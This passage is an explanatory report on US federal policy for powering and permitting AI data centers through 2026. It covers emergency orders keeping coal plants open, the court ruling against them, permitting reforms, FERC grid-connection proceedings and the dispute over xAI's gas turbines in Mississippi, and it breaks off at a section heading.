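| Culley | Indiana, coal | 104 MW | 23 December 2025 | Renewed to at least 21 June 2026, against the owner's wishes |
| Craig | Colorado, coal | 446 MW | 30 December 2025 | Renewed in 2026 |

In June 2026 Wright ordered a Florida coal plant to stay available. *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026) identifies it as the Stanton Energy Center in Orlando. Advocacy groups challenged the order within weeks (Williams, 2026, *Advocacy groups challenge DOE’s decision to keep Florida coal plant alive*).

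The order for Eddystone is much easier to defend than the one for Culley. PJM called on Eddystone during the summer heat waves of 2025 and again during Winter Storm Fern, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Online in Mid-Atlantic* (2026). Both the department and NERC also expected greater shortages in PJM than in MISO. Culley's owner, CenterPoint, asked the department in a letter not to renew the order, describing the unit as "an inefficient and increasingly unreliable asset" that would need substantial investment. The department renewed it anyway, according to CleanTechnica's *In Court, Sierra Club & Earthjustice Argue Against the Illegal Coal Plant* (2026). Even when running, the 104 MW unit could supply only a small part of a large AI campus's power.

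### The department's case in court

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. They had to ask the department to reconsider before suing, and it refused. Three judges heard the case in Washington on 15 May 2026, almost a year after Wright issued the order and nine months after it expired.

The department argued that Congress had defined an emergency broadly. Its brief, which Utility Dive quotes, said the law "does not require imminence or an unexpected development". The wording gives this some support, because Congress wrote of a "sudden" increase in demand but did not apply that word to a shortage, and "other causes" could cover a great deal. The department also stressed that Congress had left the remedy to the secretary's judgment and had not required any particular analysis before an order.

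The legal argument had a practical argument behind it. If a secretary has to wait until a shortage is about to begin, the plant he needs may already have closed. On this view, acting early prevents blackouts that would endanger lives, and keeping one plant too many costs little by comparison. Wright made the point publicly in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Coal-Fired Generation Operational in the Midwest* (2026), claiming that having coal plants available at times of high demand "saves lives".

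Judge Cornelia Pillard asked the department's lawyer, Robert Stander, what would limit a secretary who could act on any shortage he foresaw. Stander replied that an order must have "substantial evidence commensurate with the scope of the order", according to Inside Climate News. That standard requires proof, but it would still let a secretary act on a well-supported forecast of a shortage ten years away. Some of Stander's own evidence was a poor fit, because he cited the department's July 2025 grid report, which it published about six weeks after the order he was defending.

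Another exchange, reported by Canary Media, concerned climate change, which may require action now even though scientists expect much of its damage later. If a distant risk counts as an emergency, a later president could use section 202(c) to force utilities to connect and run wind farms. Lucas Wollenzien, arguing for Michigan, answered that officials should use the section only as a last resort, and that state regulation and regional planning exist for long-term problems.

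### The ruling of 11 September 2026

The judges ruled unanimously against the department. Pillard wrote the opinion, interpreting section 202(c) based on its text, its place in the Federal Power Act and the history of state control over power plants.

She began with the ordinary meaning of the text and concluded that an emergency is an identified risk of a substantial supply shortfall that calls for immediate action. In doing so, she rejected the department's claim that a shortage need not be imminent.

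Pillard then read section 202(c) together with the two subsections before it. Section 202(a) helps states and utilities plan for enough power by cooperating voluntarily in regional organizations such as MISO. Section 202(b) lets FERC order a generator to connect and sell power, but only if a state or utility asks. Only section 202(c) lets the federal government step in without a request. She inferred from this sequence that Congress meant section 202(c) to be essentially a last resort.

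For almost a century, states have decided which power plants their utilities build, expand and close, while the federal government has regulated wholesale sales and transmission between states. Past energy secretaries used section 202(c) for short crises and left long-term planning to the states. This history also supported Pillard's conclusion that federal intervention should be rare, and lawful only when states, utilities and regional grid operators are unable or unwilling to respond.

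The court held that the section applies to a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that requires "immediate action by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states". Wright's reasons for the first Campbell order did not meet that test. Pillard also warned that Wright's reading would invite frequent interventions that "threaten the stability of the energy market" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). An investor deciding whether to build a replacement plant has to guess whether the old one will close, so repeated federal orders could discourage the construction that the department wants.

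One reasonable objection to giving states so large a role is that MISO covers fifteen states that share power, so a state may approve a closure that makes sense for its own customers but leaves its neighbors short. The objection is weaker in Campbell's case, because MISO had also approved the closure, and two of those neighbors, Illinois and Minnesota, were suing to let the plant close.

The court's test makes it hard to use section 202(c) for AI's expected demand. If a forecast shows a shortage in 2030, states and grid operators have time to build plants, delay a closure themselves or make data centers wait. The secretary could still act in a sudden shortage, whatever caused the demand, for example if several large data centers began drawing power just as a winter storm disabled gas plants.

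### After the ruling

The ruling struck down an order that had expired more than a year earlier. By then Wright had renewed it five times, and Campbell was still running under the latest renewal. Each renewal is a new order that opponents have to challenge separately, and the first challenge took far longer than the 90 days an order lasts.

In late October 2026 the department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It disputed the panel's reading of its emergency power as a last resort, arguing that the Act does not require it to "subordinate, delay, or defer to the actions (or inaction) of states or utilities", as quoted in Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). The following month a coalition of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the panel had restricted the department's powers "at a hard moment for the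 grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Under federal appeals rules, a timely request for rehearing normally delays the date a ruling formally takes effect. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, had predicted in May that the losing side would probably go to the Supreme Court.

Wright issued the seventh Campbell order on 13 November without waiting for an answer. Environmental groups responded that they were "evaluating all legal options", according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. The other challenges are also before the D.C. Circuit, whose later panels must follow the September ruling unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. Unless a court blocks the current order, Consumers must keep Campbell staffed, supplied with coal and ready to run through 12 February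 2027, and longer if Wright renews it.

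## Faster federal permits and federal land for data centers

Emergency orders can keep an old power plant open but cannot approve a new data center, so Trump used Executive Order 14318 in July 2025 to tell agencies to speed up federal reviews and permits for large AI data centers and their suppliers. By late 2026 agencies had carried out several of his instructions, with modest results. Most data centers stand on private land and need little federal permission. A Supreme Court ruling in 2023 and an act of Congress in December 2026 made larger changes to the permits they do need.

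### Which projects qualify

Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, defines a data center project as a facility that adds more than 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity demand for AI work, such as training or running models. That is roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes. The order also covers the things data centers depend on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, transformers and chips, and the factories that make such equipment. Power plants count if they run on gas, coal, nuclear or geothermal energy, or can otherwise supply steady power on demand. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Watt's Next?*, points out that this excludes wind and solar, although new transmission lines would help them too.

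A project can qualify in any of four ways:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as the Commerce Secretary determines.
- It adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Any data center that meets the definition adds more than 100 MW, so it qualifies without meeting the other three tests. Those tests matter mainly for suppliers. For example, a cabinet secretary could designate a small transformer factory but not a small data center, because the definition would still exclude the data center.

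A qualifying project is eligible for faster procedures, and for loans, grants and tax incentives that Trump asked the Commerce Department to organize, but it still needs its permits.

### Federal money and environmental review

A large federal loan can bring a project under NEPA. In 2023, Congress excluded loans and other aid when an agency has too little control over how the recipient uses the money. Opponents warned in *Key NEPA rollbacks in debt ceiling bill* that this could exempt fossil fuel projects and unsettle decades of case law. Trump's Order 14318 requires agencies to presume that they lack enough control to trigger a review if federal aid covers less than 50% of a project's cost.

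Suppose a company builds a 300 MW data center on private land with its own money, and the site has no federally protected wetlands. The project easily qualifies under the order, but no federal agency has to approve or fund it, so NEPA doesn't apply and an exclusion from NEPA review saves no time. If the company expected to wait one year for county approval and five for a grid connection, it will still wait that long. It might benefit indirectly if the utility needs federal permission for a power line to the site.

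Suppose a project costs $2 billion and the Energy Department lends $900 million of it. The loan covers 45% of the cost, so the department starts by presuming that NEPA does not apply. If it lent $1.1 billion, or 55%, it would have no such presumption and would have to decide whether it had enough control over the project to require a review. A developer who wanted $1.1 billion could avoid that question by borrowing $990 million, just under the limit.

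The federal share of a project's cost is a poor measure of federal control. An agency that lends 45% of the money can demand a say in the design and schedule, while a grant for 60% may come with few conditions. Because Congress made control the test, opponents could challenge a 45% loan by showing that officials closely supervised the project. The presumption also covers only the funding, so if the same project needs a federal permit to fill a wetland, that permit is a separate federal action.

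The House of Representatives later voted 221 to 196 for the SPEED Act, which would have put a broader exemption into law. Under the bill, federal funding alone would not make a project subject to NEPA, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Bipartisan SPEED Act Aims to Streamline NEPA Environmental Reviews for Federal Grant*. A supporter quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive said the bill would help the country "lead the world in the AI race".

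### New and borrowed exclusions

The White House's AI Action Plan had proposed new categorical exclusions for routine data center work, as the law firm Sidley describes in *White House AI Action Plan Signals Environmental Regulation Reform for Data Centers* (2025). Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that might help and told the White House environmental council to coordinate new ones.

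NEPA also lets an agency borrow an exclusion that another agency has already established, which is quicker than writing one. Agencies did this several times in 2026:

- In February the Air Force borrowed 16 from the Energy Department, including ones for radio towers and stormwater control, according to the Department of Energy's *Department of the Air Force Notice of Adoption of Multiple DOE CXs* (2026).
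- In June the Energy Department took two from the Agriculture Department, which it announced in *DOE Adoption of Department of Agriculture CXs (June 16, 2026)* (2026).
- In July it took one from the Coast Guard for new construction on land that meets certain conditions, in *DOE Adoption of U.S. Coast Guard CX L14 (July 13, 2026)* (2026).

The Air Force and Coast Guard examples are general rules, so they help a data center only if officials can fit its buildings, roads or drainage into them. The Department of Energy (2026) listed electric vehicle battery factories as one use of the Coast Guard exclusion. An exclusion that suits a small coastal building may not suit an AI campus covering hundreds of acres. Agencies must check for "extraordinary circumstances", conditions that could make a normally minor action harmful, and a court could overturn an approval if they skip that check.

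The Energy Department also created a new exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors in February 2026, which raises separate questions about reactor safety.

Agencies have more freedom over their review procedures than when Trump took office. The White House council's repeal of the government-wide NEPA regulations took effect in April 2025, and the Department of the Interior (2026) issued its own procedures the following February. An agency can now simplify its reviews without waiting for the council to change a central rule, but a developer who deals with three agencies may have to follow three sets of procedures.

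### The permitting dashboard

Congress created the FAST-41 program in 2015 to coordinate reviews of large infrastructure projects. The federal Permitting Council gets the agencies involved in a project to agree on a timetable and posts it on a public dashboard, so the developer and the agencies can see if any agency falls behind. The program doesn't change the environmental standards.

Trump told the council to consider publishing schedules for qualifying data centers and to speed their move into full coverage, which brings closer coordination. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that data storage projects were already eligible, so he was mainly telling the council to use the program more.

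Data centers were slow to join the federal FAST permitting program. The Permitting Council's *FY25 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 85 active projects in the year to September 2025, 43 of them mines. The first data center entered in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026). The data center company QTS was expanding its campus near Richmond, Virginia, and the Army Corps of Engineers was leading the federal permitting.

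In June the council added a much larger project, an AI data center with its own power plants at the Energy Department's decommissioned Portsmouth site in Ohio. In *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026), the council predicted the project would be the largest AI data center in the world. Montana joined the federal program in October. According to KTVQ's *Montana joins federal fast-track permitting program as concerns grow over proposed Broadview* (2026), this raised the question of whether a disputed data center there could now move faster.

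The program's time savings are hard to determine. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous legal site, puts them at roughly 18 months, citing the council's list of accomplishments. The first data center entered the program only in April 2026, so that figure must come mainly from other kinds of projects. A fair test would compare similar data centers inside and outside the program, but too few have entered so far.

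### Wetland permits

If filling a wetland would do minimal harm, a developer can use a nationwide permit, the Army Corps's standing approval for a type of activity. For many of these permits, the developer must notify the Corps first, and can usually start work if the local office does not respond within 45 days. More harmful projects need an individual permit, which requires the Corps to review the site.

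The Action Plan proposed a nationwide permit for data centers with no advance notice and no acreage limit, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Trump's order was more cautious and asked the Army to decide within 180 days whether data centers needed their own permit. The Army Corps of Engineers instead added AI data centers to the examples in Permit 39, an existing permit for commercial developments, and kept its advance notice requirement and half-acre limit on wetland loss. In *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications*, Sidley calls this a compromise. The revised permit took effect on 15 March 2026.

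Some data centers could already use Permit 39, so the Army Corps' change to it mainly removed doubt about eligibility. The environmental group NRDC still objected to the change as "a new shortcut for data centers" in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*.

The best figures on speed come from the Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026). In fiscal year 2024, the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a nationwide permit notice and 253 days for an individual permit. A developer who redesigns a site to fill 0.4 acres instead of 0.6 might therefore save about six months. These averages predate Trump's order, so they don't measure its effect. Smaller fills would also probably take less time to review under any system.

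Permit 39 is little use to the largest projects. Landers (2026) reports in *OpenAI data center would fill 72 acres of wetlands* that OpenAI needs permission to alter 72 acres of wetlands for a data center in Effingham County, Georgia, which is 144 times the permit's half-acre limit. The Army Corps sought public comment on Google's data center proposal in Arkansas in April 2026. In Federal News Network's *Army Corps reviews Google data center proposal, seeks public input* (2026), Jay Townsend said of the Corps' review that the focus was on helping the applicant "get to 'yes'" with a proposal that complied with the law.

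The Supreme Court had already made a much bigger difference in 2023, when it sharply reduced the number of streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects. Willson (2026), in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, reports on a POLITICO analysis of 95 Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. The analysis identified at least 26 data centers under construction in sensitive streams and wetlands with streamlined permits, and dozens more with no wetland permit.

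Trump's officials have extended the effect of the ruling. After the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told its staff to interpret the ruling more narrowly, the developers of a Stargate data center in Milam County, Texas, withdrew their permit request. They had concluded that federal law no longer covered the wetlands on their site, which is more than 600 acres. Changes in wetlands policy also sped up a $6 billion project in Arkansas, according to *Inside the federal push for a $6 billion data center* (Cline, 2026). A proposed federal rule could save months on other projects near wetlands, though Bisnow's *EPA Rule Change Speeds Up Wetland Projects* (2026) notes that state rules would still apply.

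Besides speeding up decisions, these changes free developers who no longer need a federal permit from any conditions the Corps would have attached, such as restoring wetlands elsewhere to make up for those destroyed. Neighbors can also go without notice before construction begins. Krista Meredith, a nurse practitioner near Canton, Ohio, learned of an Amazon-backed data center when construction equipment was already on the site. The Corps had issued the only required federal permit months earlier without giving the public a chance to comment.

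### Species, polluted sites and federal land

The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult wildlife officials about actions that could harm protected species. For federal sites chosen for data centers, Trump told agencies to consult once about the common construction work they expect over ten years, so they don't have to start from scratch on each project. This could avoid a lot of repeated study of roads and foundations.

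A general study can also miss local conditions. *Litigators build toolkit to fight AI data centers* (Farah, 2025) describes the Birmingham darter, a recently discovered two-inch fish that lives in a single creek system in Alabama. Developers of a proposed 700-acre data center nearby had asked the local utility for an estimated 2 million gallons of water a day. A national study of construction methods would be unlikely to detect the risk to the fish.

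Trump also asked the EPA to identify polluted land that data centers could reuse, including brownfields, where suspected or known contamination complicates redevelopment, and Superfund sites, where the government is dealing with hazardous waste. Building on old industrial land can spare farms and forests, but construction can disturb contaminated soil if the cleanup is inadequate. Within two days of the order, critics raised concerns about the use of polluted sites and public land, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Plan to Speed Permitting for AI Criticized Over Land Use* (2025).

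On the day Trump signed the order, the Energy Department named four of its own sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Portsmouth, the Ohio site now in FAST-41, is a fifth site. Trump told the Defense Department to competitively lease suitable land on military bases when the secretary thought it desirable and the project would support the department's needs.

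Leasing federal land is a federal action, so NEPA applies to the project even if it would not have applied on private land. This is a drawback for a developer in a hurry, and it makes exclusions from NEPA review more useful on federal land than in the 300 MW example. But the developer also gets a large site from a government that wants the project, which can be worth more than avoiding a review.

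### The permitting law of December 2026

Permitting reformers argue that slow reviews make useful projects expensive and uncertain even when agencies eventually approve them. Full environmental impact statements took an average of 4.5 years, and a quarter of them took more than six, according to White House figures reported by TechInformed. Few data centers need one, but the transmission lines and pipelines that serve them may. A court can also cancel an approval after construction has begun, which makes lenders cautious.

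Congress addressed these complaints in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports faster permitting, called it "the most comprehensive permitting bill yet" in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main changes:

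| Subject | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over an environmental review | Six years | 150 days |
| What a court can do about a flawed review | Cancel the approval | Send the review back for correction |
| Who can sue | No requirement to have commented | Only those who commented during the public comment period |
| Length of a nationwide water permit | Five years | Ten years |

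If a court found that an agency had ignored a power line's effect on a river, the old rules allowed the court to cancel the approval and stop construction while the agency started again. Now the approval stands while the agency corrects its study. This protects the developer from a long delay over a fixable mistake, but the line may be finished before the agency completes the correction, when a better study can do little to protect the river.

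The new limit on who can sue also makes public notice more important, because a neighbor who first hears about a project after the comment period can no longer sue. This problem matters most when agencies shorten or omit public comment, as the Interior Department did for some energy projects in 2025.

In the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), a coalition of community, labor and environmental groups objected to the permitting bill, fearing it would bring more gas-powered data centers, which would increase air pollution and demand on water supplies. Other climate groups supported the bill, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

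Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both some supporters' claim that the law would not help data centers at all and the idea that it is simply a gift to the industry. Congress included protections meant to stop utilities from charging other customers for certain infrastructure that large data centers need. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*, developers get faster approvals in exchange for possibly higher costs.

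Congress passed the law a little over sixteen months after Trump signed Order 14318, through ordinary votes and without an emergency declaration. Its restrictions on lawsuits bind the courts, which an executive order could not do. The law will take longer to affect construction because agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

### Local refusals

Neither the order nor the law gives a developer local zoning approval, a gas turbine or an immediate connection to the grid. Gibbs reports that developers commonly wait four to seven years for a connection in areas with little spare grid capacity. Faster permits for transmission lines could shorten some of those waits, but factories would still have to make the transformers and turbines.

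Public opposition to data centers grew quickly while officials worked on permits. In Heatmap's polling, the share of Americans who would oppose a data center near their home rose from 42% in 2025 to 71% in 2026. Opponents cite water use, noise, pollution and electricity bills, and some distrust developers who keep their plans secret. Andy Bockis, a lawyer for data center developers, told Farah that companies often cannot provide details early because they are still waiting for a series of approvals. He acknowledged that projects generally move faster when developers respond to residents' concerns.

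Trump responded to the opposition on 31 August 2026 by writing on social media that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement" (quoted in International Business Times, *Trump Warns Cities Against Rejecting Data Centers*, 2026). He also wrote that plenty of other places wanted them. If that is true, one town's refusal moves a project and may delay it, but does little to help China. His claim about China is more plausible if many places refuse at once, or if the alternative sites have no power available.

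At least 106 data centers, worth about $198 billion in planned investment, were blocked or delayed amid community opposition in the first half of 2026, according to the monitoring group Data Center Watch (reported in Liu, Thornton and Stock, *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, Bloomberg, 2026). The count combines delays with cancellations, so it does not show how much computing capacity the country permanently lost.

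In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 total bans. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states, including Texas, Georgia and New Mexico, had campaigned on pauses or new restrictions. Texas had 30.2 gigawatts of proposed data centers in September, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures that Gibbs cites. Many of them may never be built, but a state with that many proposals can affect where the industry expands.

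The December law weakens some state powers, including those to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate transmission lines. But states and local governments keep most of their authority over zoning and building permits, and Liu and colleagues note that the vast majority of data centers are on private land. Developers have begun to make concessions. Amazon stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about planned projects, and Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects companies to offer towns more visible benefits, such as roads, schools and hospital improvements. Several more local votes on restrictions are due by early 2027.

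## Grid connections and on-site gas turbines for data centers

A data center that has all its permits often still has to wait for a grid connection. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked federal regulators to speed up connections for large customers. Thirteen months later, regional grid operators had only just proposed new rules. Some companies generated their own power in the meantime. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran dozens of gas turbines near Memphis without the air permits that a power plant of that size normally needs. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were exempt.

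### Why a connection takes years

A developer tells the utility where it wants to connect and how much power it will draw. Engineers add that demand to a grid model and simulate the hours of the year when the grid is under the most strain, including hours when a major line or power plant has failed. If a line would overload or the voltage would drop too far, they design an upgrade and estimate its cost. The developer then has to commit money or give up its place in line. When one project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it, because they had assumed its upgrades would be built.

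Building the upgrades usually takes longer than studying them, since a utility needs land, permits and scarce equipment for a new line or substation. A customer that can reduce its power use at busy times can sometimes avoid the upgrade. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW) and already carries 800 MW at its busiest. A data center that draws 300 MW would overload it by 100 MW, perhaps for only 50 hours a year. The utility can build a second line, or the data center can agree to use 100 MW less during those hours and connect much sooner.

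If the utility builds the line, it can charge the data center directly or spread the cost across all its customers' rates. Spreading the cost is reasonable when everyone benefits from a stronger grid, but much less so when the line is needed only for one customer.

Authority over grid connections is also split between federal and state regulators. FERC, the federal energy regulator, oversees how power plants connect to high-voltage lines. It has historically left the connection of large customers to the states (JD Supra, 2025). A data center that brings its own power plant can therefore need approval under both sets of rules.

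### The Energy Secretary's proposal

On 23 October 2025, Wright sent FERC a draft proposal for national rules on connecting large loads (very big electricity customers) to the grid. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose rules to the commission. FERC must consider such a proposal and take final action on it, but can decline to adopt it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking* (2025). Wright asked for a decision by 30 April 2026.

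Wright called the timely connection of large loads, including AI data centers, an "urgent issue". In a passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025), he wrote that these loads would need "extraordinary quantities of electricity". Although he used the language of the AI race, he followed an ordinary procedure. He invoked no emergency power, and FERC invited public comment within days.

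The proposal covered new customers above 20 MW that connect directly to interstate transmission lines. That threshold is a fifth of the one for data center projects in Trump's permitting order, so the proposal would have reached many factories too. Wright argued that FERC could regulate these connections for the same reasons it regulates power plant connections: standard terms prevent discrimination between grid users, and such large connections directly affect wholesale prices, which FERC oversees.

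Wright offered a faster route to customers that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. He asked whether grid operators could finish studies for them in 60 days. He also wanted engineers to base their study of a data center with its own power plant on the power it would draw from the grid. A 300 MW data center with a 250 MW plant would count as 50 MW. It would need equipment to keep it from drawing more, because otherwise a breakdown at the plant could suddenly put the other 250 MW on the grid.

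Wright proposed that large customers pay for 100% of the grid upgrades that the studies assign to them. But he also asked whether they should get the money back through credits, as many power plant owners do under a 2003 FERC rule. Full credits would turn a customer's payment into a loan and move the cost of the upgrades into the transmission rates that everyone pays.

Mark Christie, a former Republican chairman of FERC who had earlier regulated utilities in Virginia, asked who would bear the costs and whether Wright was extending federal authority into matters that states normally regulate, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Requests Acceleration of Large Load Interconnection* (2025). Those are the two objections that matter most to states. Wright answered that states would keep control of retail sales and of where power plants go, but his answer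 leaves out the terms of connection. A state that controls those terms can make a developer protect other customers before the power flows, and it would lose some of that leverage under a federal rule with a short deadline.

### What the commission did

On 18 June 2026, instead of adopting Wright's national rule, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing terms for large customers or propose better ones within 60 days. In its announcement, FERC called faster access to power critical to "leading the global race on artificial intelligence". Chairman Laura Swett argued that six separate orders would bring lasting reform sooner than a single national rule.

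The orders covered faster studies, fair sharing of transmission costs, data centers with their own power plants, and new kinds of service for flexible customers. They did not themselves change any grid operator's terms, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC said it was not intruding on the states' authority over power plants or retail rates. Christie, who called Wright's version a "very flawed regulation", praised this approach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*.

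The orders do not cover some of the places where developers most want to build. Most of Texas has its own grid operator, ERCOT, which is not among the six, and Georgia has no regional operator. FERC Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the commission would impose solutions if the six operators failed to act, adding, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (quoted in Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

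Another dispute over state jurisdiction arose in October 2026, when FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, to cut power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected it because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The plan resembled the flexibility Wright wanted to reward, but would have imposed cuts on customers who had not volunteered for them.

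Grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own power supply, and clearer information about costs.

FERC had suggested that studies for large customers could take 60 to 90 days, according to the National Law Review. PJM's one-year timeline is at least four times as long, though it would also cover power plants. Faster studies would not speed up the delivery of transformers. Flexibility matters more than the deadline because faster studies help most when a data center can connect without a major upgrade.

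### The ratepayer pledge

In its June orders, FERC guards against unfair costs among transmission customers, such as utilities, but leaves household bills to the states. The White House addressed household bills through its voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which large technology companies signed in March 2026, promising to pay for the power supply and grid upgrades that their data centers need.

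The pledge resembles the payment condition in Biden's revoked data center order but lacks its legal force. A household whose bill goes up cannot sue a company for breaking the pledge. To make it binding, state regulators have to write it into rates and contracts, including terms that make a company keep paying for a new power line if it cancels the data center or uses less power than it requested.

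The pledge also does little about costs that are hard to trace to one customer. For example, no single AI company caused the losses from keeping Michigan's Campbell coal plant open, so none would have to cover them under a promise to pay its own way.

### Air permits for on-site turbines

A company that can't wait for a grid connection can burn natural gas beside its data center, as Trump urged at Davos in January 2025. A gas turbine works much like a jet engine, using hot exhaust to spin a generator. Buyers of large turbines may wait years for delivery, but smaller ones on trailers can be running within months. Turbine exhaust contains fine particles, nitrogen oxides that help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

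Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review program, a company normally needs a permit before it starts building a major source of pollution. In areas that meet federal air standards, a new plant counts as major if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, or 100 tons for certain types of plant. The permitting agency examines the plant's effect on local air and requires the best available pollution controls. Review before construction matters because controls are easier to design into a plant than to add later, and because officials find it harder to refuse a permit once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

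After Trump's permitting order told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise its rules for data centers, the agency focused on what companies may build before getting a permit. It announced its plan in September 2025 and formally proposed it on 11 May 2026. In its press release, EPA (2026) said companies could start on cement pads, wiring, piping and support structures without a permit. Turbines and other polluting equipment would still have to wait for one, and the emission limits would not change.

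EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin said the proposal would help "advance the next great technological forefront", as quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Plan*. His claim is weaker than the AI Action Plan's warnings about China, and the change can be justified without a stronger one. A concrete pad emits nothing once it is built. If a permit takes twelve months and the foundations take five, a developer who can lay the foundations while waiting for the permit might finish up to five months sooner.

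The drawback is that a half-built site puts pressure on officials. A company that has finished its foundations has already chosen the location and much of the layout, so an agency that wants the turbines farther from a school would be asking it to abandon that work. EPA could reduce this pressure by making clear that agencies must ignore money a developer spends before getting a permit.

EPA also issued guidance the same day on operating permits, which plants need in addition to construction permits. The guidance allows the agency's review to run at the same time as public comment, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026). This shortens the process, but EPA staff may complete much of their review before they see local people's comments.

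Although EPA loosened some requirements, it ruled early in 2026 that large trailer-mounted turbines of the kind xAI was using need permits before they can run, as the environmental law group Earthjustice notes in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice represents the people suing xAI.

### xAI's turbines in Southaven

xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, and its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The company began running 18 trailer-mounted turbines there in the summer of 2025. By April 2026 there were at least 27, able to generate at least 495 MW, according to a complaint by the civil rights organization NAACP. Court filings put the number at 57 by June, as Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports. If the later turbines were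 the same size as the first 27, the plant could by then generate about 1,000 MW, roughly as much as a large nuclear reactor.

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permits. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than twelve months. In March 2026 it approved permits for several permanent turbines and authorized the trailer-mounted ones until the permanent ones were ready, according to a letter from Governor Tate Reeves quoted in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

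"Mobile" is an odd description of these turbines. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Federal law defines a stationary turbine as one that is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", as quoted by DeSoto County News. A turbine that generates power while parked on a trailer fits that definition. Any turbine that arrived in August 2025 and was still there in September 2026 had also exceeded the twelve-month limit.

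The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP alongside Earthjustice, also accuses xAI of running at least 35 turbines without the required permits at its original Colossus site in Memphis, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

Earthjustice estimates that the 27 Southaven turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. That amount of nitrogen oxides is almost seven times the higher threshold for a major source. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde.

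These figures describe the turbines' potential emissions, which determine whether the turbines need a permit. They don't measure actual emissions or what people nearby breathed. Gizmodo reported that nobody was monitoring emissions when there were 46 turbines on the site, because Mississippi treated them as temporary. As a result, there are no measurements from that time to show whether the plaintiffs' estimates were too high.

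### The lawsuit and the national security argument

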